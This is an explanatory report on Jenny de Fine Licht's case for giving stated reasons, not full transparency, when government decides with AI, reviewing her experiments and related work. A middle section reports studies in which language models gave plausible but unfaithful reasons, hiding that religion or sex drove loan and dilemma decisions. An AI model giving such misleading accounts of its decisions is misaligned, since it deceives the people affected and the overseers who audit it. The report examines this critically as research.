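# Jenny de Fine Licht on how government should explain decisions made with AI

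## Who Jenny de Fine Licht is and the distinctions she uses

Jenny de Fine Licht is a professor of public administration at the University of Gothenburg who studies how openness in government affects people's willingness to accept government decisions. She argues that when a public agency makes decisions with artificial intelligence (AI), it should by default give people reasons they can understand and make clear who is responsible. She thinks this is a better default than opening the whole process to the public, including source code and data, because full openness can make people less willing to accept the decision.

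She has made this case in one paper, *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, which she wrote with Karl de Fine Licht and published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2020. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Karl de Fine Licht* page, he holds a doctorate in practical philosophy and is associate professor in ethics and technology there. The two took findings from political science and social psychology, most of them about human decision-makers, and reasoned from these to AI, by which they mean machine learning and predictive analytics. They ran no experiment for the paper, and they concede that the analysis rests on "a considerable number of assumptions and guesses".

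Karl de Fine Licht has kept writing about AI in government. For instance, he has written about a decision-support system in the Swedish labour market and, with Folland, *AI in Public Decision‐Making*, which discusses how to weigh an AI system's harms against its benefits. Jenny de Fine Licht is not an author of either work, so they should not be taken as evidence of her views. The Swedish version of her University of Gothenburg profile lists several dozen titles from 2015 to 2025. The 2020 paper is the only one about AI, though the university warns that the list is incomplete.

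Her other work is about hard decisions that people make. The University of Gothenburg's *Jenny de Fine Licht* page, updated in September 2026, lists three current projects, on where to put solar and wind power, where to put public services, and misconduct and whistleblowing in political parties. None is listed as being about AI. A recently finished project is closer to this report's subject. The university's *Justifying hard decisions* page describes it as a study of how politicians explain unwelcome decisions, especially school closures, and whether the explanations make people more willing to accept them.

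The interest goes back to her dissertation, de Fine Licht (2014), *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, which examined the belief, common in political rhetoric, that more openness makes people trust decision-makers and accept their decisions. She identified four ways this might happen. Openness could lead to better decisions, which earn trust; people could find openness fairer than secrecy, whatever it reveals; they could come to understand the decisions better; or they could feel more able to hold somebody to account. The AI paper returns to all four as arguments for full openness and tries to answer them. The dissertation reported five experiments built on written scenarios, with mixed results for openness and an early sign that stated justifications alone might do as well as fuller disclosure. Throughout, she assumed that transparency is a fundamental democratic value and asked how it affects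 public opinion.

### Legitimacy in the eyes of the public

That question requires a definition of legitimacy, and hers follows the sociologist Max Weber's descriptive sense of the term. In *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, a Paris workshop draft that became a book chapter five years later, De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010) define perceived legitimacy as a belief among the public that the appointed decision-makers have the right to decide and that their decisions should be accepted. Researchers can measure this belief with a questionnaire. It also matters to governments in practice, because people who hold it are more likely to comply voluntarily. Compliance alone does not prove that they hold it, since some people obey only for fear of getting caught.

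Normative legitimacy, by contrast, depends on whether an exercise of power is in fact justified, whatever the public believes. If a benefits agency's model wrongly turned down applicants from one district, but the agency sent each of them a courteous and plausible letter, its perceived legitimacy might be high while its normative legitimacy was poor. If a newspaper then exposed the error, perceived legitimacy would rightly fall. De Fine Licht and Naurin write that when openness brings corruption or other misbehaviour to light, a loss of perceived legitimacy may be highly valuable from a normative point of view.

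The AI paper deals with the descriptive side. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht recommend stating reasons "if perceived legitimacy is the goal", a condition they repeat. They think the goal matters a good deal because a government that cannot count on acceptance has to resort to coercion, which is costly, inefficient and morally troubling. But a disclosure policy that wins acceptance could still fail to expose an unjust system.

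Trust is harder to keep apart from perceived legitimacy. The 2010 draft treats the two as related but distinct, with trust in a decision-maker making people more likely to see the decisions as legitimate. For example, a parent may distrust the local council and still accept that it has the right to close a school. In her experiments, though, the concepts overlap. *Det är inte över förrän det är över* (de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson 2023) summarises, in Swedish, a study of a fictitious school closure. Participants were asked how far they accepted the process and the decision, and how much they trusted the decision-makers. The study treated all these answers as aspects of perceived legitimacy, so a rise in "legitimacy" there may be partly a rise in trust.

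### What an agency can be open about

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht define transparency more formally, saying that an organisation becomes more transparent when an actor (A) makes its workings or performance available (B) to another actor (C) by some means (M). Their example is a government that uses an algorithm to predict which prisoners will reoffend, for use in parole hearings. If the government (A) releases the source code (B) to the public (C), perhaps on a website (M), it has become more transparent. Who C is matters a great deal, because de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht have doubts about releasing code to the general public but do not object to giving it to auditors or researchers who can make sense of it.

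They adapt a distinction from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge to describe what an agency discloses. An agency can make public only the decision. It can add the reasons for the decision, which is transparency in rationale. Or it can let people see how it reached the decision, including the deliberations, data and code, which is transparency in process. The Swedish parliament, as de Fine Licht and Naurin describe it, illustrates the difference. Parties usually settle the votes behind closed doors, in committee or in talks between coalition partners, and then use the open debate in the chamber to present their reasons. An earlier study of schools, *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011), contrasts the same practice of giving careful reasons afterwards with "fishbowl transparency", where outsiders can watch the whole process.

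Mansbridge had in mind a politics in which voters choose representatives they trust. *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2008) contrasts two ways for voters to get what they want from a representative. They can assume that the representative's interests conflict with their own, and so monitor and punish. Or they can pick someone who already shares their aims and has a verifiable reputation for honesty and competence, and then spend little effort on monitoring. Giving reasons without deliberating in public suits the second approach well, because voters already had grounds for confidence. The borrowed distinction does not settle whether citizens have comparable grounds for confidence in an agency and the firm that supplies its software.

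The 2010 version of transparency in rationale covered the content of a decision and the facts and reasons behind it. The 2020 version, which applies the concept to AI, adds information about who can be held accountable. It also allows a narrative of how the decision came about, as long as people can follow it and it does not open up the process itself. This makes the line between rationale and process a little blurry.

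In a co-written paper, de Fine Licht tests the kinds of transparency on a sketch from the British comedy series *Little Britain*. A claimant waits while an official types details into a computer, then looks up and says, "Computer says no." The claimant has learned only the decision, and the scene is funny because people expect a public official to give a reason they could rationally accept, even when the answer goes against them. Suppose the official then turned the screen round to show a decision forest, a model that combines the results of many branching tests, and declared that the claimant had seen the whole process. In the paper's view, this would only make the scene more absurd, because the claimant would have far more information and still not know why the answer was no.

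The example also doesn't fit their scheme neatly. They treat the three kinds as degrees of openness because an agency can hardly show its process without showing its reasons, or give its reasons without revealing what it decided. That is mostly true of a committee meeting, where anyone who listens to the members argue will hear their reasons. It isn't true of the official's screen, which shows the whole process but no intelligible reason. They say only that the ordering holds in most cases, and many of the exceptions may involve machine learning.

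In the 2010 draft, de Fine Licht and Naurin also distinguish information that an institution releases about itself from information that comes out through a third party, such as a reporter or a whistleblower. An institution that controls the release can stage it. After television cameras arrived at meetings of the European Union's Council of Ministers, the former commissioner Margot Wallström remarked that "we are gaining weight", because the real discussions had moved to long lunches beforehand. The AI paper does not repeat this distinction, but it is relevant there because the agency that made a decision nearly always writes the stated reasons itself.

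### The three phases of an AI system

With an AI system, people make consequential choices long before it produces a result for anyone. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht divide the work into a goal-setting phase, a coding phase and an implementation phase. They use "full transparency" to mean transparency in both rationale and process in all three phases. They illustrate goal-setting with a system that ranks buildings for renovation, an example that could easily be extended to the other two phases.

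Suppose that a municipality wants such a ranking for its housing. In the goal-setting phase, its politicians choose the system's aims, the data it may use and the weight each aim gets when two of them conflict. The system might consider how long ago each building was renovated and which renovation would be most cost-effective. These aims conflict when the building that has waited longest would not be cost-effective to renovate. A council can leave that trade-off vague in a policy document, but it must give the system a specific weight, which is why the authors call such choices highly political. Under full transparency, the public would see the council's deliberations, including the arguments and the weightings it considered and dropped. Under transparency in rationale, the council would tell the public that it ranked waiting time above cost-effectiveness, give its reasons and name the body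 that decided.

In the coding phase, programmers build the system and try to bring it up to standard. They select and clean the training data, meaning the past cases from which the system learns, and decide how accurate it has to be and how far its error rates may differ between groups. For the housing stock, patchy records might make the system misjudge the oldest buildings. Under full transparency, the municipality would publish the programmers' deliberations along with the training and test data. Under transparency in rationale, it would say why it chose those data, what level of error it accepted and who approved the result. The authors point out that few politicians can read code, so whoever approves the system may be vouching for it on a programmer's word. They add that politicians depend on experts in virtually every policy area.

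The implementation phase begins when the municipality starts using the ranking, probably with an official who makes the formal decision on the system's advice. Full transparency here means disclosing the source code, which the paper places in this phase and not under coding, and records of how officials use the system. Transparency in rationale means that the tenants of a building near the bottom of the list are told in plain language why their building comes late, who is accountable for that and where they can appeal.

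The phases overlap. Officials may find that the ranking unintentionally disadvantages some group and send the system back for changes. A new majority may want other priorities, and politicians sometimes revise their goals once they see what they mean in practice. So the reasons given at the start of the project can go out of date while the system is still in use.

### Explaining and justifying

At each phase the agency owes the public reasons. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht call these the "justification or explanation" of a decision, and use the two words almost interchangeably. An explanation is an account of what produced a decision, such as which facts about the building were used and how they were weighted to put it in 140th place. A justification is a set of reasons for thinking the decision right, or at least acceptable. For example, the council put the longest-waiting tenants first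 because they had lived with the worst conditions.

A good answer can contain both an explanation and a justification. In the paper's example, a bank's AI system turns down a loan and reports that a loan of this size requires a certain amount of collateral, that a certain percentage of people with less than that have defaulted, and that the customer is 100 short. The shortfall explains the refusal, and the default rate is meant to justify the rule. But either can be given without the other. An agency might accurately explain that an applicant's postcode lowered the score without justifying why a postcode should count. It might also offer a justification that was constructed to look good but played no part in the decision. This is window-dressing, which the paper treats as an obvious objection to its view.

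The difference matters for how far her earlier research can support the AI paper. In the school-closure study, de Fine Licht and colleagues counted politicians as explaining a decision when they cited the values they had put first, such as access to qualified teachers and suitable premises. Strictly speaking, that is justification. The AI paper cites techniques that give explanations in the strict sense. They come from explainable AI, the research field that tries to make the output of models understandable, and include counterfactuals (what would have had to be different for the answer to be yes) and pictures of what a model has learned. Even if parents accept a closure more readily when the council appeals to better teaching, a claimant may not accept a refusal more readily when software lists the factors behind it.

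## Why she prefers stated reasons to full openness

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht argue in their AI paper that full transparency often fails to raise perceived legitimacy and sometimes lowers it, while transparency in rationale can bring most of the hoped-for benefits with less of the harm. When they wrote it, many people assumed that opening the "black box" of an AI system would make the public trust it. They think there are good arguments for this view, including some that its supporters had not yet made, and they answer four that Jenny de Fine Licht had identified in her dissertation.

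### Four ways openness might win acceptance

One argument for full transparency is that it leads to better decisions, because people behave better when they are watched. This applies to the programmers who choose the training data as well as to the politicians who set the aims. De Fine Licht and her co-author reply that once a system is in use, publishing its code would help ordinary people only if they could follow it. The code would have to be much simpler than today's, which would make it easier to game and give firms less reason to innovate. They also worry about the effect of an audience while goals are being set and code is being written. They quote the philosopher Sissela Bok, who argued that all organisations need "some shelter" to reach decisions. It is hard to change your mind in public or ask a question that sounds stupid, and politicians dealing with AI will have many such questions.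 Politicians may also play to their own voters when a faulty system needs fixing quickly.

Requiring officials to give reasons afterwards could keep much of the discipline of full openness without having people watch them decide. An official who expects to explain a decision must work out beforehand how she could justify it, a point the authors take from John Stuart Mill. The argument about gaming is weaker, because people can game stated reasons too. If a benefits agency tells applicants which answer on the form led it to reject their claim, some of the next applicants will change that answer. Published code can also be useful without everyone understanding it, since one journalist with a programmer's help could find a flaw and tell everyone else.

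The authors also doubt that full openness would help people understand decisions. If an agency released everything from all three phases, people would struggle to find the relevant part, whereas a stated reason is short enough to read. A stated reason also suits people with little interest in politics, who will not monitor government themselves but can respond when someone raises an alarm. The authors take this contrast between patrols and fire alarms from the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and if people know only what the agency tells them, a plausible reason for a bad decision will not alarm anyone.

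One argument for full openness is that it gives voters more control. Officials know more about their own work than the voters who gave them power, and openness narrows that gap, so voters can give new instructions or remove the officials. De Fine Licht and her co-author answer that people may suspect that the published code is not the code in use, or that it contains a back door. Even people who trust the release may feel less in control once they see how complicated the system is. A short reason and a named official give people somebody to hold to account.

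This fits poorly with de Fine Licht's earlier work. In their 2010 draft, de Fine Licht and Naurin wrote that openness reduces uncertainty about officials mainly through transparency in process, because a rational observer can always dismiss stated reasons as "cheap talk". The AI paper relies on stated reasons to reduce this uncertainty and does not explain why the earlier worry no longer applies. The draft also describes a frustration effect, in which people feel more powerless when they learn more about what officials do but cannot act on it. The AI paper allows for this by assuming that there are adequate ways to hold officials accountable. Without them, a refusal letter signed by a named official might only add to the frustration.

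Finally, people may find openness fair in itself. Somebody who cannot follow a neural network might still appreciate that the government hid nothing. De Fine Licht replies that real decision-making is messy and people who see it may be disappointed. She and Naurin give the example of British surgeons who feared that cameras in operating theatres would damage faith in their work. Surgeons often operate to loud rock music, which looks careless but may help them concentrate for eight hours. Giving reasons, by contrast, signals respect and may help people accept a decision that goes against them. De Fine Licht suggests that publishing code and data could plausibly disappoint people too, but the argument works best for meetings, because people are unlikely to be disappointed by code they cannot read. Overload and suspicion are better reasons to doubt that publishing code would help.

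### The loan refusal with figures

The paper's example of a refused loan uses letters for most of the amounts, so the figures here are invented. A customer asks for 200,000 kronor and offers 49,900 as collateral. The clerk, using an AI system, tells her that a loan of this size requires 50,000 in collateral, because 12% of past borrowers with less than that defaulted. If she thinks this is unfair, she can put her case to the clerk, who must then start an appeal.

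The customer now knows the rule, why the bank has it, which fact about her determined the decision and what would change it. She would have learned none of this from a printout of the model. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses a credit example, similarly argues that formulae and numerical weights do not help the applicant, and neither does simply saying that the bank used AI.

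Still, the reason could be true and clear but rather poor. The 12% default rate covers everyone below the line, including people who offered no collateral. Suppose there were 1,000 of them, and 100 of the 400 with no collateral defaulted, but only 20 of the 600 with some did. The customer belongs with the 600, whose default rate was about 3%. If borrowers just above the line default at about the same rate, the bank has little reason to treat her differently from them. She could make a strong appeal with those figures, but they are in the bank's data, and the bank has little incentive to include them in its explanation.

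The clerk can answer for applying the rule correctly, but he probably did not choose the threshold or approve the model. The paper's scheme can handle this division of responsibility, since it calls for reasons and responsible people in all three phases. But it does not specify who should hear the appeal, and if the clerk just runs the application again, the customer will probably get the same answer.

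### What the authors do not claim

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht recommend stated reasons as a default, with room for exceptions. They would still let auditors and researchers see the code, because expert scrutiny may improve decisions and so make people more likely to accept them. Politicians and officials may need to see inside the system for the same reason.

De Fine Licht and her co-author also say only that stated reasons have "the potential" to provide enough perceived legitimacy. They admit to their "assumptions and guesses" and list what they would need to know, including which reasons a democracy should allow, how to present them, and whether people react differently when the reasons come from an AI system. They add that a justification can work only if it reaches people who pay attention to it, understand it and accept it as legitimate.

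### Window-dressing by people and machines

The paper's default of stated reasons rather than full openness makes insincere reasons harder to detect. If only the decision-making process can show whether officials meant the reasons they gave, closing it protects those who didn't.

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht base their reply on the work of Daniel Naurin, Jenny de Fine Licht's co-author on the 2010 draft. Naurin (2007) studied business lobbyists in the European Union, presumably the most market-minded people in politics, to test the theory that publicity civilises politics. *Backstage behaviour?* (2007), a related article, compared lobbyists in public and private settings in Sweden and the EU. They conclude from this work that powerful people do not behave in completely opposite ways when nobody is watching. Even in private, lobbyists have to "get dressed for politics" and offer serious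 arguments.

This is some comfort, but a lobbyist in a private meeting still has somebody to persuade, so a serious argument made there may not be the lobbyist's real motive either. The finding also causes a problem elsewhere in the paper, because the defence of closed meetings depends on people behaving quite differently in front of an audience, while the case for playing down window-dressing depends on that difference being modest. Both could be true if privacy makes people more candid without making them more selfish, but the lobbying evidence does not establish that.

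De Fine Licht and Naurin give a better reply in the 2010 draft, where they describe how insincere reasons can bind the people who give them. After the Berlin Wall fell, some western governments made grand statements about their closeness to eastern Europe. When the eastern countries later wanted to join the EU, those governments were reluctant but could not refuse without looking like hypocrites. A council that claims to put the longest-waiting tenants first may find it awkward to do otherwise next year. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) proposes another partial safeguard, which is to count only the grounds that were on file when the official decided.

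That safeguard is harder to apply to an advanced AI model. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), such a model's reasons exist, "if anywhere", in patterns of internal activity that people cannot yet interpret. The model can still produce fluent reasons on request. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can both assess an application and write the refusal letter. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what drove the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by adding a detail to the case. The explanation should mention the detail if, and only if, it changes the decision.

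*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests of seven models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, approved one and rejected the other without citing religion in either answer. In one answer it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, and in the other it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the religion changed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

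The effect is small, but it is a serious problem for the argument in favor of stated reasons, because the rejected applicant would have received roughly the letter that de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht recommend, one that gives a relevant financial reason in plain language.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. They had other AI models make the predictions with and without the explanation, and measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

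gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, going from 80% to 86% correct is a gain of 30%, because it removes 6 of the 20 points of error. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, so a model's own explanations seem to contain some information about how it decides.

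But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five of the predicting models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when it could have swerved into four women. Its stated reason was to avoid taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men. An average gain does little for a claimant who gets a misleading explanation. Agencies also can't count on bigger models to solve this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) associates each doubling in size with 12 percentage points more faithfulness, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among commercial models.

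One response is to judge AI systems by the reasons they give, as we often judge people. *Follow the Norm* (2026) argues that even reasons constructed after a decision are useful evidence, because they reveal a model's priorities. In the religion example, however, they revealed only respectable priorities. A more promising response is to design the system so that its decisions depend on the reasons it gives. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system for matching patients to clinical trials in which changing the conditions named as decisive must change the decision.

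The loan customer could try this herself by coming back with another 100 kronor. If the bank refused again for a new reason, she would have grounds to doubt the first one. She would need to be cautious if a language model made the decision, because such models can answer identical questions differently, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes. Even if her second application succeeded, she would not know whether the bank would have lent to somebody of another religion who had 49,900 kronor. To find that out, somebody has to put many altered applications through the system, as Arcuschin and colleagues did without looking inside the models. So an agency could let outsiders test its system without publishing the code, but the paper's case then depends on its exception for auditors.

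### Whether acceptance is the right goal

Even if the reasons did persuade people, Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, who write about AI and democratic legitimacy, would still ask whether they were the real ones, because their concern is normative legitimacy. They start from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that a state must treat people as equals and that people must be able to see that it does. From this they derive a principle of publicity, which says that an authority's decisions must rest on reasons that connect the individual case to democratically made law, and that the people affected must have access to those reasons.

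They argue that machine learning threatens both parts of this principle, because its workings are opaque and its reasons are statistical. In their example, it would be wrong to fine a motorist because sports cars are associated with speeding, although the police may fine one whose car they measured above the limit. The invented loan refusal is a mixed case, because the shortfall of 100 is a fact about the customer but the rule is based on what other borrowers did. Many ordinary rules are based on statistics too, so this alone can't make the refusal illegitimate. It would be much harder to defend a risk score that compared her with past defaulters on hundreds of features and followed no rule that anyone could state.

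Beckman and his co-authors would allow opaque systems inside institutions that give public reasons for using them, provided that the bodies hearing appeals do not use machine learning. They don't conclude that agencies must publish code, and in practice their position is fairly close to the AI paper's default. The two positions differ over a reason that satisfies the recipient but played no part in the decision. Such a reason could produce perceived legitimacy but would fail the publicity test.

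Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, adds that governments owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the person affected. The community needs to know what rules and evidence a system used, whether it treated like cases alike and who authorised it. Lazar thinks "mere justification" is not enough to show this, though full technical detail is unnecessary. His example is Australia's Robodebt scandal, in which an automated system sent out thousands of notices demanding repayment of benefits. Recovering overpaid benefits would have sounded like a good reason for the notices, but a lawsuit revealed that the system had averaged people's incomes under a rule it should not have applied.

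De Fine Licht has recognised the danger herself. The 2010 draft remarks that a fall in perceived legitimacy can be highly valuable when openness exposes misconduct. It also cites research by Bauhr, Grimes and Harring, who found that in more corrupt countries greater transparency went with lower trust in institutions. If acceptance were all that mattered, those governments would do well to stay closed. The AI paper avoids having to say so by including the condition "if perceived legitimacy is the goal". But that condition cannot justify a default by itself. Anyone who recommends the default to real agencies must also believe that it will not often hide things the public ought to reject. The paper does argue that giving reasons improves decisions, but that is one of its claims that need better evidence.

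### Explained but wrong

Even a faithful explanation may leave open whether the decision was right. This point is central to the philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu's 2026 argument that justification is better than transparency. Their conclusion sounds like de Fine Licht's, but they ask what helps people recognise a correct decision rather than what makes people accept decisions.

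They imagine a cancer patient, Dave, whose doctor favours chemotherapy. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity. If Dave were told only this, he might reasonably be offended and reject the advice. But palliative care is right for him, because he comes from a culture centred on food, cares greatly about eating with his community, and would lose that pleasure during chemotherapy. The system used ethnicity as a proxy for these things that matter to him. Describing the proxy accurately would mislead him, whereas a justification would draw attention to what his doctor had overlooked.

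Muralidharan and Savulescu divide the subject differently from the AI paper, in which de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht count both explanations and justifications as transparency in rationale. Muralidharan and Savulescu count an accurate list of the factors behind an output as transparency, which they think agencies and doctors can do without. They propose using a second AI model to generate an argument for the first model's recommendation, and they accept that this argument may not match how the first model reached it. Many critics consider this window-dressing. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that the human decision-maker's reason for acting is what matters, and that an argument for a bad decision will tend to contain an error that an expert can spot.

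That relies heavily on the expert, and Muralidharan and Savulescu admit that people can fall for bad arguments. They also describe a case that an expert could easily miss. A bank's system rejects Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, because his score is below 720, but it rejects similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who sees one file at a time finds nothing wrong. Their solution is to audit the stated justifications regularly for consistency. An auditor could catch the two thresholds this way. The religion example would be much harder to catch, because the model gave no threshold to compare, and a bank's real files are unlikely to contain two applicants who differ by a single sentence.

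## What experiments show about reasons, openness and acceptance

Jenny de Fine Licht had spent about a decade testing how people react to open and closed decisions before she co-wrote the AI paper. None of her experiments involved AI. In each one, participants read a randomly assigned version of a written scenario and answered questions about it. Some might read that the decision-makers had met behind closed doors, and others that the public could watch. Because of the random assignment, a clear difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the text.

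The method has an important weakness for studying stated reasons. The researchers made up the decisions, so participants could not check whether a reason was the real one. If a version with reasons scores higher, that shows people like to get plausible reasons, but not that they would still accept the decision after learning that the reasons were not the real ones.

### A school meeting with and without a camera

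One early experiment examined a choice close to the one in the AI paper, between giving reasons and opening the process. Upper secondary students read about a school conference where student and teacher representatives met the principal to settle the rules on mobile phones in classrooms and on formal complaints against teachers. De Fine Licht and Naurin describe five versions of the story. In one, the representatives met in private and announced only the result. In another, they met in private but afterwards explained their reasons at some length.

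In the other three versions, the representatives also gave reasons, and students could watch the meeting online through a web camera. One group of students learned only that the camera was there. Another group also read an extract in which the representatives argued about the common interest, acknowledged each other's good points and were willing to change their minds. A third group read an extract in which they bargained, made demands and used threats.

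The students then rated how fair the procedure was. They rated the closed meeting without reasons as less fair than any of the alternatives. They rated the respectful deliberation as fairer than both closed meetings and the filmed meeting with no extract. Ratings did not differ significantly between the closed meeting with reasons, the filmed meeting with no extract and the bargaining. In the later working paper on the study, De Fine Licht and colleagues concluded that decision-makers can gain a good deal of legitimacy just by carefully justifying afterwards what they decided in private.

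The school study supports the AI paper in one respect. Knowing about the camera had no measurable effect beyond that of being given reasons. Publishing source code is rather like installing the camera, because most people will know that they could look but never do so.

But the highest-rated procedure was a fully open one, so the study doesn't support a general preference for reasons over openness. The finding is most relevant to the goal-setting phase of an AI system, when politicians debate its aims. If they argue well, the public might think better of them for letting people watch. The concern in the AI paper is that they would argue worse with an audience, which an experiment with a scripted debate can't test.

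The bargaining version also fits poorly with the paper's claim that seeing messy decision-making disappoints people. These students read about threats and still found the procedure fairer than a closed meeting with no reasons. The 2010 draft does not report a significant difference between the deliberating and bargaining versions, so it is less certain than it might seem that polite deliberation made the difference. The students also rated only the procedure, and a student who thought it fair might still refuse to put her phone away.

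### Choices people would rather not see

De Fine Licht's study of health care used a more painful subject than mobile phones. Ordinary citizens read that the health authorities, short of money, would stop paying for in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and spend more on psychiatric care for adolescents. Most participants read a newspaper article that also described how the decision was made. In some articles doctors had made it, and in others politicians had, with or without first consulting a panel of citizens. The articles also varied in whether they presented the decision in a good or a bad light. A control group learned only what the authorities had decided.

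De Fine Licht and Naurin report that the control group afterwards trusted the health-care institutions most, significantly more than even the people who had read a favourable article about citizens taking part. Yet specialists in health-care priorities often argue that authorities should set priorities openly because this makes hard choices legitimate.

De Fine Licht and Naurin explain the result with the theory of taboo trade-offs, which comes from Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock. In this theory, people organise social life in four basic ways: they share things as a community, defer to rank, return like for like, or put a price on things. People can make sense of a choice that stays within one of these ways, even if it is painful, but a choice that crosses them, such as between a human life and a sum of money, offends people because the two have no common measure. Governments still have to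 make such choices. Any budget for road safety implies some limit on what the state will pay to save a life, and people can tolerate this as long as nobody says it explicitly.

The IVF result fits the theory but does not prove it. The control group also knew which treatment had lost funding and which had gained it. Both were medical care, so the decision was not clearly a trade of life for money. Perhaps the people who were told nothing about the decision-making procedure imagined a better one than any the articles described.

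The study also provides little evidence about stated reasons, because the articles varied who decided and how, not whether the authorities justified the decision. If anything, its results are a problem for one part of the AI paper's recommendation, that agencies should say who is responsible. Every article that identified the decision-makers left its readers less trusting than people who knew nothing about them. But those articles also described the procedure, so the results don't show whether identifying the decision-makers or describing the procedure lowered trust.

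In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), de Fine Licht tested the theory more directly by comparing an ordinary decision (closing a library and giving the money to a non-profit organisation) with one that touched on life and death (building pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers). According to a summary by Business of Government (2014), an American website on public management, 1,032 people took part. Participants read that the process had been closed, that the decision-makers had explained their reasons afterwards, or that it had been fully open. They rated how fair it was and said whether they would accept the decision or protest.

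People who read about a fully open process for the library decision tended to accept the result even if they disagreed with it. In the road case, full openness made people more willing to protest, while reasons given afterwards made them less willing. The road result is the clearest evidence in her early work for favouring reasons over full openness in decisions about safety, but it gives an agency no grounds to prefer a closed process for ordinary decisions like the library.

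A library and a road differ in many ways besides danger to life, and with one example of each it is hard to know which difference mattered. In Business of Government's summary, the fully open process also involved the public while the decision-makers were deciding. People who imagine taking part and losing may protest for that reason, rather than because of anything they saw. The summary also reports de Fine Licht as holding that some transparency is always better than none, which is hard to reconcile with the IVF study. But her dissertation, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, argues that openness can reduce legitimacy when a decision involves life and death.

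The theory of taboo trade-offs could matter more for AI than for committees, because an AI system needs exact weights, while politicians can stay vague. If a system ranked patients for surgery, publishing its weights would make the trade-off explicit, which is what Fiske and Tetlock expect people to resent.

But an honest statement of reasons would also reveal the trade-off. If a patient is low on the list because her operation costs too much for the extra time it would probably give her to live, an agency can't explain the ranking truthfully while keeping the trade-off vague. So agencies have the strongest motive to give a reason other than the real one when full openness would most reduce acceptance.

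### Being open and looking open

People also may not notice how open a process really is. In *Transparency actually* (2014), de Fine Licht reports an experiment with 1,099 participants that separated how open a political decision was from how open people thought it was. Those who thought the process was open also thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But they based this impression largely on cues, such as a statement by an outside source, and much less on how open the process was. She found no direct effect of actual openness on acceptance. She concluded that governments will have trouble winning acceptance through transparency reforms, since people judge political decisions largely on other grounds.

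If that is right, an agency that publishes its code probably won't gain much public acceptance by doing so. It might gain more if a respected auditor said publicly that the system is open to inspection. Auditors could then affect acceptance directly, as well as by improving decisions.

Unfortunately, a misleading cue might work just as well. De Fine Licht and Naurin had already noted in 2010 that decision-makers who only create an impression of openness can benefit because people see openness as fair. The finding also doesn't particularly support giving reasons. It shows that actual openness is a weak way to change minds, and giving reasons might be a weak way too. Acceptance may even partly cause the impression of openness, since people who like a decision have little cause to suspect that something was hidden.

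### Explaining a school closure to parents

The best evidence that reasons change minds comes from a 2022 study by de Fine Licht, Mattias Agerberg and Peter Esaiasson about a fictitious school closure. Earlier research had concentrated on what happens before a decision, especially whether people get a say. De Fine Licht and her colleagues asked what politicians can still do after making an unpopular decision.

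In one experiment, 2,911 people read that their own municipality was closing a school, and half were told to imagine that a friend had a child there. In a second, 3,704 people imagined that their own child went to the school. Participants in both gave their immediate reaction and then read how the politicians had handled the closure. The accounts differed in how the politicians announced the decision, whether they explained it, and whether they let those affected influence how it was carried out. They also differed in what had happened beforehand, chiefly whether parents had been able to give their views.

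The imagined parents were harder to win over than the general public, but they responded well when the politicians told them directly, explained what good the closure could do and gave them a say in carrying it out. They also liked having a dialogue before the decision, but the later steps helped with or without one. De Fine Licht and colleagues also recommend compensating the people affected, for example by making sure that a village that loses its school still has somewhere to meet, but they describe positive effects on the parents only for the other three steps.

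This gives the AI paper some support because the explanation worked on people who were losing something. It also worked without a good process before it, which matters for an agency that can't let every applicant help design its system. But the study compared politicians explaining their decision with politicians explaining it less, not with politicians opening up their deliberations. It therefore shows that reasons are worth giving, but not whether they are better than full transparency.

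The explanation also promised better teaching to the people who lost the school. A person who is refused a disability benefit usually gets nothing from the refusal, so an agency would have to justify it by citing fairness to others or its limited budget. Parents could also help decide practical matters such as school transport, while a claimant whose appeal fails may have nothing left to influence.

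De Fine Licht and colleagues add that real municipalities often fail to explain their decisions at this stage. Their representatives refer people to earlier inquiries, insist that the process is over or wait until angry residents summon them to a meeting. The researchers also stress that a written story is very different from a real conflict, in which families and whole communities may have a lot at stake.

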